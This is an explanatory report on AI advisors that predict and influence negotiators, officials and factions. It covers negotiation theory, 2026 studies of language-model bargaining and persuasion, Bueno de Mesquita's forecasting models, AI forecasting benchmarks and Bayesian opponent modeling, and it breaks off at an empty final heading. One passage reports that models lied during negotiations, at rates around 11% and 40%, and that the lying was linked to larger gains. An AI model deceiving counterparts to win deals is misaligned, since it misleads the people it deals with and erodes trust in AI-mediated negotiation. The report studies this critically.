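# AI Strategic Advisors That Predict and Influence Rival Decision-Makers

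## What a strategic advisor does and the bargaining terms behind it

A strategic advisor is an AI system that tells its user how other people are likely to decide something and what to do about it. The person or organization it advises is its principal. A target is anyone whose decision the principal wants to predict or change. Targets can be the other party in a negotiation (a counterpart), a public official such as a regulator or legislator, or a political faction. The CIA, for example, already has a chatbot that imitates foreign leaders.

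People did this work long before software did. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Tommy Thompson, an adviser who had once lived with the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev, suggested that President Kennedy pledge not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed their nuclear weapons. The pledge let Khrushchev announce that he had saved Cuba. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) uses the story to show the value of knowing an opponent. Thompson judged what Khrushchev needed, which is prediction, and came up with an offer that changed what Khrushchev did, which is steering. Steering covers any act meant to change a target's decision, from making a better offer to lying.

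### Predicting and steering come apart

Two experiments from 2026 suggest, from opposite directions, that a system able to identify what the other side wants won't necessarily get a better deal.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models bargain over a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and color, and each side had its own private weights for them. In some runs, the researchers gave one side a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers were identifying the seller's priorities with an accuracy above 0.7. Informed sellers also improved, but more slowly.

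Telling only the seller about the buyer did not appear to help the seller. On a scale where 0 is a party's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract, the average buyer's score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the average seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. With 100 runs per condition, the standard errors leave some doubt about whether the seller really did worse, but the buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

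The transcripts show how this happened. Sellers moved their offers toward what they believed the buyer wanted without getting anything comparable in return. The final price followed the first price named much more closely than it followed either side's actual priorities. Requiring both sides to write out a "give" and an "ask" before every offer did not make the deals more efficient.

The car experiment shows only that a system can have an accurate picture of the other side and fail to use it. It doesn't show the limit of AI's bargaining ability, because the models it tested, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the best systems of late 2026. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from MBA negotiation exercises, found that GPT-5 took 60.3% of the available gains when it negotiated the price of a property against business-school students.

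*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader has all the information about the proposals, and the target has only some of it. The researchers set the payoffs so that revealing two particular facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's preferred proposal, while revealing all the facts would lead it to choose a different one. A persuader who cannot see what the target knows and values therefore has to ask before choosing what to reveal.

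The researchers first tested persuasion on a bot that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 model, which could not see the bot's knowledge and values, persuaded it in 6% of games, below the 10% the researchers had set as chance. Human persuaders succeeded in 29%. When people took the bot's place, o3 persuaded them 51% of the time if they were playing out assigned values and 43% of the time if they were using their own. Human persuaders succeeded 34% and 37% of the time, but the differences from o3 were too small to be significant with samples of this size. In the assigned-values version, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game and mostly supplied facts. The researchers calculated that the same information would have persuaded the bot 2% of the time.

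The jump is partly because people are easier to deal with than a bot. They volunteer what they want, and when two options look equally good, they may go along with the one the other player asks for. They also almost never ended up worse off than the bot would have. The samples are small, 43 and 23 games for o3, because the researchers dropped every game in which the target's opening choice did not match its values. Knowing the target's values may still help. When o3 could see the values of people who were acting on their own values, it persuaded them in 94% of 18 games, but the improvement over games with hidden values is no longer significant under looser exclusion rules.

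Buyers and auditors need separate evidence that a system can influence people and that it understands them, because a system can forecast decisions well without being able to change them, or persuade people without understanding them.

### Advisor, coach and delegate

The same estimate of a target can reach the principal in different ways. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) used one language model for three kinds of assistance in a trading game with 243 players. An advisor proposes a move, which the person accepts, edits or ignores. A coach comments on a move after the person has drafted it. A delegate makes the move itself, and in this study the player could read its reasons but could not veto the move.

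When a buyer is about to answer a seller, an advisor would recommend offering 75. A coach would look at the buyer's draft offer of 85 and say that the seller would probably take less. A delegate would send the offer of 75 to the seller. All three may have the same estimate of the seller. They differ in who initiates an offer and who can stop a bad one, which matters a good deal when someone has to answer for the result.

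### Alternatives, limits and the zone between them

Whether "offer 75" is good advice depends on several factors, including each party's BATNA and reservation value. A party's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is what it will do if the talks fail. Its reservation value is the worst deal it would accept, usually expressed as a number calculated from the BATNA.

The Program on Negotiation's *BATNA Basics* (2012), from a consortium based at Harvard Law School, has a case where the arithmetic came too late. Jim Shapiro turned down $8.5 million for his 49% of a construction company, because he thought his fair share was $10 million. His alternative was to go to court. His lawyers could have told him that he had about a 70% chance of winning $10 million, that he would probably get $3 million if he lost, and that the case would cost $500,000. In millions, that makes:

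0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 − 0.5 = 7.4

Unless he valued the fight itself, any offer above $7.4 million was better for him than a trial, and he had refused one that was $1.1 million better.

If the most a buyer will pay is higher than the least a seller will take, the prices in between make up the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA. In the Program on Negotiation's *How to Find the ZOPA in Business Negotiations*, a job candidate wants at least $70,000 and an employer will go up to $75,000, so the ZOPA is $70,000 to $75,000. If the employer would go no higher than $65,000, there would be no ZOPA, and both would do better to walk away.

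Suppose a buyer will pay up to 100 and a seller will accept 70 or more. At any price *p* in the zone, the buyer gains 100 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 70, for a total of 30. A price of 85 splits this evenly, giving each of them 15. Now suppose the buyer learns that the seller's limit is 70, holds out for 75, and gets it. The buyer gains 25 and the seller gains 5, so 10 has moved from the seller to the buyer compared with the even split. Taking a bigger share of a fixed total in this way is called claiming value.

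Trying to learn the other side's limit is ordinary negotiating practice. The Program on Negotiation's *reservation point* page recommends estimating it, along with the counterpart's BATNA, before deciding whether to make the first offer. But the estimate has to be good. Suppose the buyer could certainly get a deal at 85, and a seller whose true limit is above 75 would leave for good if the buyer insisted on 75. Insisting gains the buyer 25 if the seller accepts and nothing if the seller leaves, while paying 85 gains a sure 15. The buyer should therefore insist only if the probability of acceptance is above 60%. If the buyer insists and the seller's limit is really 80, both lose a deal that they would have been happy with at 85.

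A buyer who knows that the seller would accept 70 may still be unable to hold the price at 75, because the seller can hold out too. The seller presumably will if it has an advisor that has worked out that the buyer would pay up to 100.

### When the same kind of knowledge helps both sides

When a negotiation is only about price, one side's gain is the other's loss. Most business negotiations involve more than price, but people often overlook this and bargain as if the total value were fixed.

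Galinsky and colleagues used an exercise in which a recruiter and a job candidate settle eight issues for points. One issue is the bonus, which is worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, who wants it low. Another is vacation, which is worth up to 4,000 to the recruiter, who wants fewer days, and 1,600 to the candidate. If they split both issues down the middle, and points change evenly between the extremes, each gets 2,000 + 800 = 2,800. If the candidate gets the whole bonus and the recruiter gets their way on vacation, each gets 4,000, which is 1,200 more. This is called creating value, and it depends on one of them finding out what the other cares about most. Like the seller's limit of 70, that is a fact about the counterpart, but here learning it can benefit both sides.

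The experiment supports this, at least among MBA students. Pairs in which the recruiter was told to work out what the candidate was thinking averaged 12,150 combined points over the eight issues, compared with 10,961 for pairs in which the recruiter had thought only about their own role. Recruiters gained about 700 points of the difference and candidates about 480.

Galinsky and colleagues also tested a harder case, the sale of a gas station in which the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum, so price alone could not satisfy both. But the seller would need a job after a long sailing trip and the buyer needed managers, so a lower price plus a job could work for both. When buyers were told to think about the seller's interests and purposes, 76% of pairs found such a deal, compared with 39% in the control group. When buyers instead tried to imagine the seller's feelings, 54% of pairs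 found one, which was not reliably better than the control group.

A higher combined score does not necessarily benefit both sides. When Cosentino and colleagues informed both sides in the car negotiation, the combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148, but buyers' scores rose by 0.080 while sellers' scores, if anything, fell slightly. A negotiator who knows the other side's priorities can also exploit them. A recruiter who learns how badly a candidate wants the bonus can offer a trade that helps them both, or can demand large concessions in return for the bonus.

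### Officials and factions are different kinds of target

These terms fit a counterpart best. A counterpart knows that it is bargaining, expects the other side to probe for its limit, can keep that limit to itself, and can get its own advisor.

An official owes a duty to the public, so there is no proper answer to what a drug regulator would settle for in exchange for an approval. An advisor can reasonably work out what evidence or legal argument would persuade her. If it starts to model what she personally stands to gain or lose, it is modeling considerations that her job requires her to ignore. She may also not know that anyone is modeling her. In the 100 and 70 example, the loser took part in the negotiation and could refuse, whereas the patients who live with a bad drug approval have no part in the decision. Some officials do negotiate, in trade talks for example, and they are then counterparts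 who also owe a duty to the public.

A faction has no single mind to predict, and even in a company, the negotiator's interests can differ from the employer's. *BATNA Basics* describes Frank, a new hire whom an equipment manufacturer sent to negotiate a major contract with a resort. Asked later about his BATNA, he said the company would have looked for another big contract. When the moderator pressed him, he added that he would probably have looked for another job. Frank might therefore have had to accept an offer that the company could have refused.

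When more people are involved, their alternatives can change as they take sides. In another of the guide's examples, four siblings have to decide the future of a family business. Mark wants to dissolve it, and he expects his sister Leah to demand a large share of the assets for agreeing. Once he has won over the other two, Leah is outnumbered and her alternative hardly matters, although her wishes have not changed. Predicting what a faction will do therefore depends largely on predicting who will side with whom, and influencing it may only require changing one member's position.

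### What a judge of such a system has to ask

Anyone judging a strategic advisor needs to know whether its predictions are accurate, whether using it changes the outcome, who loses, and whether the methods used were fair.

An advisor's accuracy is hard to judge when the principal acts on its forecasts. If an advisor predicts that a regulator will refuse, the principal acts on the warning, and the regulator then approves, the forecast looks wrong even though it may have been right about what would have happened otherwise. A usable record therefore has to include what each forecast assumed the principal would do. The forecasts also have to be about the right quantity. In the early 1990s, a Mississippi farmer asked a professor of agriculture what his riverside land was worth, and the professor estimated about $3 million. The farmer was delighted to sell it for $8.5 million to an entrepreneur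 drawn by newly legal riverboat gambling. The professor's estimate may have been correct for farmland, but nobody had estimated what the site was worth to the buyer, which could have been much more than the sale price.

Judging whether the advisor changed anything requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. If the seller would have accepted 75 anyway, a deal at 75 doesn't show that the advisor had an effect.

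One side's AI can leave the other side richer, though not in a haggle over a single price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the trading game, Zhu and colleagues found that delegates raised the gains of unassisted counterparts by 21.6%, apparently because the delegates proposed better trades. However, this was a stylized game about swapping colored chips, and the overall gain for groups with access to a delegate was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

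Zhu and colleagues used the PieArena transcripts to estimate how often each model lied while negotiating. The rate was about 11% for Grok 4 and about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models often lied more when price was the only issue, perhaps because they then had little to discuss except costs and rival offers that the other side could not check. Models that lied more than their opponent tended to take a larger share of the gains. The association was modest, but a principal who picks an advisor on deal results alone may be selecting partly for dishonesty.

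## Forecasting what competing factions will settle on

In the 1980s, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, developed an expected utility model to calculate who will side with whom, and the CIA adopted it. Researchers have argued over its forecasting record for decades. The model predates modern AI, but a language model can now supply the numbers that used to come from experts.

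### From a table of actors to a forecast

The model handles questions whose possible answers lie along a line, such as how strict a new rule will be. An analyst lists everyone who might try to shape the answer, and subject experts score each actor's position, influence and salience. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) defines position as what the actor is asking for, or seems to be asking for, which may not be what it most wants. Influence is how far the actor could persuade the others if everyone tried as hard as they could. Salience is how much the actor cares about this issue compared with its other concerns.

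Suppose a regulator is working on a safety rule, and the options are scored from 0 (no new rule) to 100 (the strictest version anyone has proposed). An actor's weight is its influence multiplied by its salience.

| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 80 | 0.9 | 72 |
| Small firms | 30 | 30 | 0.4 | 12 |
| Ministry | 40 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Regulator's chair | 60 | 70 | 0.6 | 42 |
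| Consumer groups | 90 | 40 | 1.0 | 40 |

The weights add up to 216. The weighted median is the position at which the running total of weights, counted from the lowest position up, passes 108, half the full total. Industry has a weight of 72, small firms raise the running total to 84, and the ministry raises it to 134, so the weighted median is the ministry's position, 40.

The case for predicting the median, 40, is that no other proposal can beat it. If someone proposes 50, industry, small firms and the ministry all prefer 40, and together they hold 134 of the total weight of 216. If someone proposes 35, the ministry, the chair and the consumer groups prefer 40, and they hold 132. An option that beats every rival one-on-one is called a Condorcet winner, and *Non-spatial Probabilistic Condorcet Election Methodology* (2015) treats it as the predicted outcome when anyone can introduce a proposal.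 The argument assumes that each actor prefers outcomes closer to its own position and that weight works like votes. The second assumption is doubtful when the regulator alone will sign the rule.

A simpler rule is the weighted mean, which lets every actor pull on the result in proportion to its weight:

(72 × 10 + 12 × 30 + 50 × 40 + 42 × 60 + 40 × 90) / 216 = 42.6

The two rules nearly agree here, but they come apart as soon as somebody tries to change the outcome.

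### Challenges and concessions

In the expected utility model, the weighted median is only the opening forecast. The software then takes the actors in pairs and calculates whether each would gain by challenging the other, which means demanding that it adopt the challenger's position. An actor facing a challenge either gives in or resists. The model uses the actor's salience as the probability that it resists, so one that hardly cares gives in easily. If it does resist, the challenger's chance of winning depends on how much support each side can expect from everyone else. The value of a challenge is:

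S × [P × win + (1 − P) × lose] + (1 − S) × win

S is the salience of the actor facing the challenge, and P is the challenger's chance of winning if that actor resists. The software compares the value of challenging with the value of doing nothing. If the challenger does nothing, the other actor is by default equally likely to stay put or to move toward the weighted median, and that move may help or hurt the would-be challenger.

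Suppose the consumer groups, at 90, consider challenging the chair, at 60. Her salience is 0.6, so there is a 40% chance that she gives in. If she resists, the groups have about a 19% chance of winning, because everyone else is closer to her position and the groups have only their own 40 of the 216. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, a challenge is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.19, or 0.51. If they leave her alone, she is equally likely to stay at 60 or drift toward 40. If they value those results at 0.5 and 0.3, waiting is worth 0.40, so they challenge her.

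If the chair's salience were 1.0, she would never give in, the challenge would be worth only 0.16, and the consumer groups would do better to wait. Higher salience in this model therefore both gives an actor more weight and makes the actor harder to move.

Each member of a pair makes this calculation and estimates how the other sees it. An actor that expects to lose a confrontation moves toward the other's position. The software then recalculates the median and goes through the pairs again, until the positions settle.

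### How a forecast becomes a plan

An advisor working for the consumer groups can use the same table to look for changes that would produce a stricter rule. These are the results of several such changes, before any rounds of challenges.

| Change | Weighted median | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 42.6 |
| Chair's salience rises to 1.0 | 40 | 44.6 |
| Ministry's salience falls to 0.2 | 40 | 43.0 |
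| Both of these | 60 | 45.2 |
| Ministry's position moves from 40 to 55 | 55 | 46.1 |
| Consumer groups ask for 100 instead of 90 | 40 | 44.4 |

If the median is the right rule, getting the chair to care more or the ministry to care less has no effect alone, but doing both moves the outcome by 20 points. If the mean is the right rule, doing both moves it by less than 3, and the consumer groups would do better to try to change the ministry's position. They could also gain a little by exaggerating their demand, which is useless under the median. Two advisors with identical information about the actors could therefore recommend different campaigns, and a client who paid for the median-based plan could get almost nothing if the mean was the right rule.

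The ministry's position matters so much because no other actor has a position between 30 and 60. *Non-spatial Probabilistic Condorcet Election Methodology* points out that an actor at the median with gaps around it can shift the group's outcome by changing its own position.

The jump to 60 is also fragile. After both changes, the chair and the consumer groups have a combined weight of 110, against 104 for the other three. If the experts had scored industry's influence at 87 instead of 80, a difference I doubt any expert can detect, the median would have stayed at 40.

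CIA analysts used the model to explore changes of this kind. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) quotes Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, who described testing "what if" scenarios to see how much change was possible and how quickly. The tests also produced a list of political factors to monitor. If the forecast outcome was far from a head of government's position, the analysts took that as a sign that the leader was vulnerable. Feder said they foresaw the collapse of several governments this way.

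*Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes its goal as a reliable way to "predict and engineer policy outcomes". Sending the chair new injury statistics might raise her salience, and creating a crisis elsewhere for the ministry to handle might lower its salience. The model represents both simply as changes to a number in the table. It can't be used to determine whether anyone can reliably bring about such changes in a real official.

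### What changed in 2011

The successor model adds a fourth score, which Bueno de Mesquita calls resolve. The name is misleading, because a high score means flexibility. An actor at 0 will accept no compromise, and an actor at 100 wants a deal so badly that it would accept any outcome. If the experts know what an actor really wants, they may also enter that instead of what it is asking for.

Actors in the new model can offer compromises, whereas in the old one they could only demand that the other side adopt their position. They also don't know whether the other side is a hawk, which would rather accept the losses from coercion than compromise, or a dove, and whether it will fight back or give in when bullied. Each actor starts with even odds on both questions and uses Bayes' rule to update them on new evidence. With five actors, the software plays 20 such games in every round, one for each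 ordered pair. Any of the four scores can change between rounds.

A proposal is credible if coercion would make the target give in, or if the proposed move, as a share of the full range of positions, is smaller than the target's resolve score. The forecast is the weighted mean of all credible proposals in a round, smoothed with the rounds before and after. The game ends when another round would leave the actors worse off overall.

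So the model's inventor has himself moved from a median toward a mean, although it is a mean of proposals rather than opening positions. He also acknowledges how much of the model's design is his own choice. He calls the stopping conditions, for example, arbitrary heuristic rules, and leaves others to test the effect of changing them. To deal with doubtful inputs, he commonly runs the model many times with randomly varied scores and reports a 95% interval around the forecast. In the five-actor example, this would quickly show how close the median is to flipping.

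### The CIA evaluation and the 90 percent claim

The model's reputation comes from Feder's evaluation at the CIA. *The New Nostradamus*, an admiring profile of Bueno de Mesquita, describes a contest between the model and the agency's analysts and area specialists. It quotes Feder as writing that the forecasts came before the events and that the model was "accurate 90 percent of the time". In 2009, the host of a Carnegie Council event on Bueno de Mesquita's new book, *The Predictioneers Game*, introduced him with the same figure and a list of clients that included the CIA, the Department of Defense and many Fortune 500 companies.

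It is unclear what the 90% is a percentage of. In *The New Nostradamus*, Feder speaks of "scores of issues". Bueno de Mesquita writes in one 2011 publication that Feder tested a model of this kind more than 1,200 times, and in another from that year he gives more than 1,700 cases. He also writes that what the 90% means "is not as clear as I would like", because most published assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy.

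Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, pointed out in 2002 that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs in Feder's 1995 evaluation were also right about 90% of the time. On that measure, the CIA could have done as well without the model by asking the analysts for their own forecasts.

Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green left out the more demanding half of the same evaluation. Feder, who called the model Policon, distinguished forecasts that were "on target", meaning near the right outcome, from forecasts that hit the bull's-eye. The model and the analysts were both on target about 90% of the time, but the model hit the bull's-eye about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts. Feder also reported that when the model and the analysts disagreed, the model was right.

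If Feder scored the cases fairly, this is good evidence that the calculation added something, since its only data came from the analysts. It also means that 60% is the more useful figure for anyone trying to influence a decision. A lobbyist choosing between the ministry and the chair needs to know whether the rule is heading for 40 or 60, and an approximate forecast may not be precise enough. The CIA has declassified many of the questions but not the years in which it asked them, so outsiders cannot easily rescore the answers.

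### Tests on European Union decisions

The European Union has provided a more open test. In 2006, Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König published *The European Union Decides*, which compared many forecasting models on the same 162 disputed issues. Experts had estimated what each participant wanted and how much it cared, on scales like the one in the example. The researchers gave all participants equal influence on decisions that needed unanimity and used a standard index of voting power for the rest.

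The expected utility model performed much worse than it had at the CIA. Achen found that a simple weighted mean of the opening positions did at least as well as any of the complex models in the comparison. If that holds generally, simulating challenges and concessions is unnecessary.

Bueno de Mesquita used the same data again in 2011 to test his new model. Each cell in the table below gives the typical (median) error, then the average (mean) error, which a few bad misses can push up. Both are in points on the 0–100 scale. All the figures assume that participants have equal influence.

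| Method | 9 extra issues with resolve scores | 37 issues with no fallback policy | 111 new issues | All 162 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 model | 7.7 / 8.9 | 8.2 / 16.9 | 12.9 / 23.4 | 12.7 / 22.8 |
| Expected utility model | 18.5 / 21.5 | 10.0 / 29.4 | 20.0 / 31.1 | 20.5 / 30.2 |
| Weighted median of opening positions | 20.0 / 29.4 | 5.0 / 19.8 | 20.0 / 27.9 | 20.0 / 28.2 |
| Weighted mean of opening positions | 12.5 / 11.8 | 8.6 / 19.4 | 14.5 / 23.8 | 14.4 / 22.5 |

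The old model was less accurate than the weighted mean on every set of issues. On the three larger sets, its average error was also larger than that of the weighted median it started from, so the rounds of challenges made the forecasts worse.

The new model did much better. Over all 162 issues, it was about as accurate as the weighted mean, with a slightly lower typical error but a slightly higher average error. It was clearly more accurate than the weighted mean on the nine extra issues, the only ones for which experts had estimated resolve. But nine issues is a very small sample, and the advantage depended on those estimates. When Bueno de Mesquita replaced them all with a neutral 50, as he had to do for the other 162 issues, the model's average error on the nine rose from 8.9 to 22.2, almost twice that of the weighted mean.

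He attributes the weak overall results to the EU being the wrong place to test a model of coercion. Its members deal with each other year after year and trade favors across issues, and the model cannot represent those side deals. Also, 125 of the 162 issues had an existing policy to fall back on. He expected harder bargaining on the 37 issues without one and on the 111 that were new rather than amendments, so he analyzed each group separately. He also ran a regression to select the methods that best explained the actual outcomes. It selected the new model for both groups, along with the old model in a weaker role for the 37 issues. For the full set, it selected only the weighted mean.

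He had raised this objection in 2004, before losing, when *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* questioned whether the EU tests were mixing repeated games with single-shot ones. But in the 2011 test of his own model, he knew the outcomes in advance, chose the subsets, and preferred equal influence partly because it fitted the results better. He also reports a rival that may be stronger, a bargaining model tested by Gerald Schneider and colleagues in 2010, which had an average error of 19.5 on the full set.

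For someone using a model to influence a decision, I think the size of the errors matters more than the ranking of the methods. Across all 162 issues, even the better methods in the table missed by an average of more than 22 points, which is larger than the difference between a rule at 40 and a rule at 60. The EU tests checked only forecasts of what would happen, so they provide no evidence about what would have happened if someone had changed an actor's salience.

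### Inputs, code and scoring

Achen's result and the nine issues both suggest that much of the forecasts' accuracy comes from the experts' scores. Bueno de Mesquita fairly replies that the weighted mean also uses influence and salience, which researchers knew to collect because of theory. Even if the simulation adds little, asking experts for three separate scores may draw more out of them than asking for a forecast. A buyer can cheaply test whether an expensive system beats the weighted mean by computing that mean from the same table.

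The method's secrecy is harder to excuse. In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011) complained that nobody had clearly set out the model in the open literature, despite many publications about it. The three worked for Australia's defense research organization and had to reconstruct the model from what various publications revealed. Bueno de Mesquita has since put versions of the newer software online, including one for students and academic researchers, so others can run it on their own data. But running the software doesn't let them inspect how it works, and his 2011 paper doesn't explain many of the rules for changing scores between rounds.

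Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for showing how badly experts predict political events, pointed out in a 2009 review that a high hit rate doesn't by itself show skill. A forecaster can be right 90% of the time by predicting that it won't rain in Phoenix, and can predict every war by predicting war all the time. Bueno de Mesquita quotes and answers the review.

In reply, Bueno de Mesquita lists some of the questions that the CIA and others put to his models, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, what the Philippines would do about American military bases, and whether a dispute over wage indexing could bring down the Italian government. These questions were clearly hard, but the list doesn't show how many of the answers were right. He also points to hundreds of forecasts that were published in journals and books, or accepted for publication, before anyone knew the outcomes,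 so anyone can score them.

Tetlock also questioned whether beating individual experts means much, since averaging many people's forecasts usually does that too. The EU tests don't settle this, because they averaged the actors' positions, not experts' forecasts. Bueno de Mesquita instead compared his new model with a forecast that nothing would change. He gave the model data from 1980 on about 100 countries and had it predict how democratic each would be in every year from 1981 to 2008. The no-change forecast did better in the 1980s, but the model did better on almost every measure after 1990. The model saw no data from after 1980, but its designer knew that the Cold War had ended and that many countries had become more democratic. A forecast of no change was also bound to do badly in those decades.

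### What AI adds

A language model can read speeches, consultation responses and news reports and fill in the five-actor table in minutes. It can then repeat this with different documents to show how much the scores vary. For parts of his 2009 book, Bueno de Mesquita relied on students' internet searches instead of experts, and he judged the resulting forecasts about Pakistan quite accurate. If students can supply usable inputs this way, a current AI system very likely can too.

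But the CIA and EU tests used scores from human experts, so their results may not apply to scores from a language model. Public documents show what an actor wants others to believe about its position. An expert may also know that a minister is bored with the issue and would readily settle. Running a language model a hundred times on the same press releases won't uncover that, and close agreement between runs could make the scores look more reliable than they are. Tests on past decisions could also overstate the system's accuracy, because the model's training data may include the outcomes.

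An advisor could also skip the table and ask an AI system directly how strict the rule will be. As of 2026, AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events, which makes this a better idea than it was a few years ago. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

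The choice of bot still matters. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and when Wilson ranked bots and people individually, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. A buyer should therefore ask for the record of the particular system on offer, since the record of AI in general will make a weak system look better than it is.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions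 in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

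Contest questions, such as "Will the regulator adopt the rule by March?", are public and have clear answers by a fixed date. "What would the ministry settle for?" usually doesn't meet those criteria. An advisor also has to predict what will happen if its principal takes a particular action, and contests mostly don't include questions of that kind.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

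An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead a principal who wants to influence a decision. For example, an AI system might correctly predict that if the chair starts to care more about the safety rule, the rule will probably be stricter. The reason might be that a fatal accident would both make her care more and change the ministry's mind. A lobbyist who made her care more in some other way would then see little effect. The principal needs a causal forecast, which isolates the effect of the one thing the principal can change.

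Alexander suggests that AI could approximate one by making forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which would be far too much work for a person but would only somewhat raise the cost of using an AI system. At least one company already tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. Real decisions happen only once, so the institute is testing causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

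## Working out what a counterpart wants from its offers and words

The models in the last section use scores that experts supply. A manufacturer negotiating with a new parts supplier rarely has such experts, but it has the supplier's offers and what the supplier says while making them. Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have used this kind of evidence to build opponent models, which estimate a counterpart's preferences, limits and likely next moves. The first such models were for software that bargains with other software.

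There is little evidence of what a counterpart wants because negotiators hide their priorities, fearing that the other side will exploit them. Offers are harder to withhold because nobody can bargain for long without making some.

### Weights, hypotheses and Bayes' rule

Most opponent models assume that a counterpart judges an offer one issue at a time and adds up the results. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, a survey of the field, write the value of an offer as a weighted sum:

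u = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Each *e* is the counterpart's rating, from 0 to 1, of what the offer gives it on one issue. Each *w* is the weight of that issue, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a supplier gives price a weight of 2/3 and the delivery date a weight of 1/3. An offer with the supplier's ideal price and a delivery date the supplier rates at 0.4 is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the supplier. With the weights swapped, the same offer would be worth 0.6. The formula leaves out interactions between issues, as when a supplier can deliver early only if the order is small.

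The buyer doesn't know the weights, so its advisor keeps several hypotheses about them and gives each a probability. After every offer, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / Σ P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hⱼ)

P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before the offer, and P(E | H) is the chance of seeing that offer if the hypothesis is true. The denominator sums over all the hypotheses so the new probabilities add up to 1.

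Take just two hypotheses, "price matters most" and "delivery matters most", and start them at 0.5 each. The supplier now refuses to move on price but agrees to deliver a week sooner. Say this has a probability of 0.6 if price matters most to the supplier, and 0.15 if delivery does. The probability of the price hypothesis becomes:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.8

If the supplier does the same thing in the next round, the calculation starts from 0.8 and gives 0.94. An advisor would then probably suggest paying the supplier's price and asking for fast delivery in return.

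### Where the probabilities come from

The result in this example depends entirely on the figures 0.6 and 0.15, which nobody can observe. An opponent model has to derive them from an assumption about how people bargain, usually that a counterpart gives way first on whatever it values least.

Hindriks and Tykhonov use a more exact version in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (2008), and several later negotiating programs use their method. They assume that a counterpart opens with the best deal for itself and then makes each new offer worth 0.05 less to itself than the last. By round 4, an offer should be worth about 0.8 to the supplier. The offer in the example above is worth 0.8 under the price hypothesis and 0.6 under the delivery hypothesis, so the price hypothesis fits better.

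How much better depends on a setting called σ, which expresses how sure the modeler is about the assumed rate of concession. The probability of an offer falls off along a bell curve as its value *u* under a hypothesis moves away from the expected value *u′*:

P(E | H) ∝ exp(−(u − u′)² / 2σ²)

This one offer raises the probability of the price hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.88 with σ at 0.1, but only to 0.62 with σ at 0.2. The supplier's behavior is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the modeler's confidence. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that too much confidence can produce wrong results. A buyer of such a system should ask what it assumes about concessions and how much its estimates change when that assumption changes.

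The number of hypotheses also grows quickly with the number of issues. Five issues can be ranked in 120 ways, and if the counterpart's preferences within each issue could follow any of ten curves, there are 12 million combinations. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore offer a version for larger negotiations that updates each issue separately but is somewhat less accurate.

They tested the method against another program that followed a fixed strategy, and judged the method by the deals it reached. They left for later work the question of how closely the learned preferences matched the real ones. In *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, Chang and Fujita say that most such methods perform poorly against varied opponents because they assume too much about how an opponent concedes.

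### Bluffing against the model

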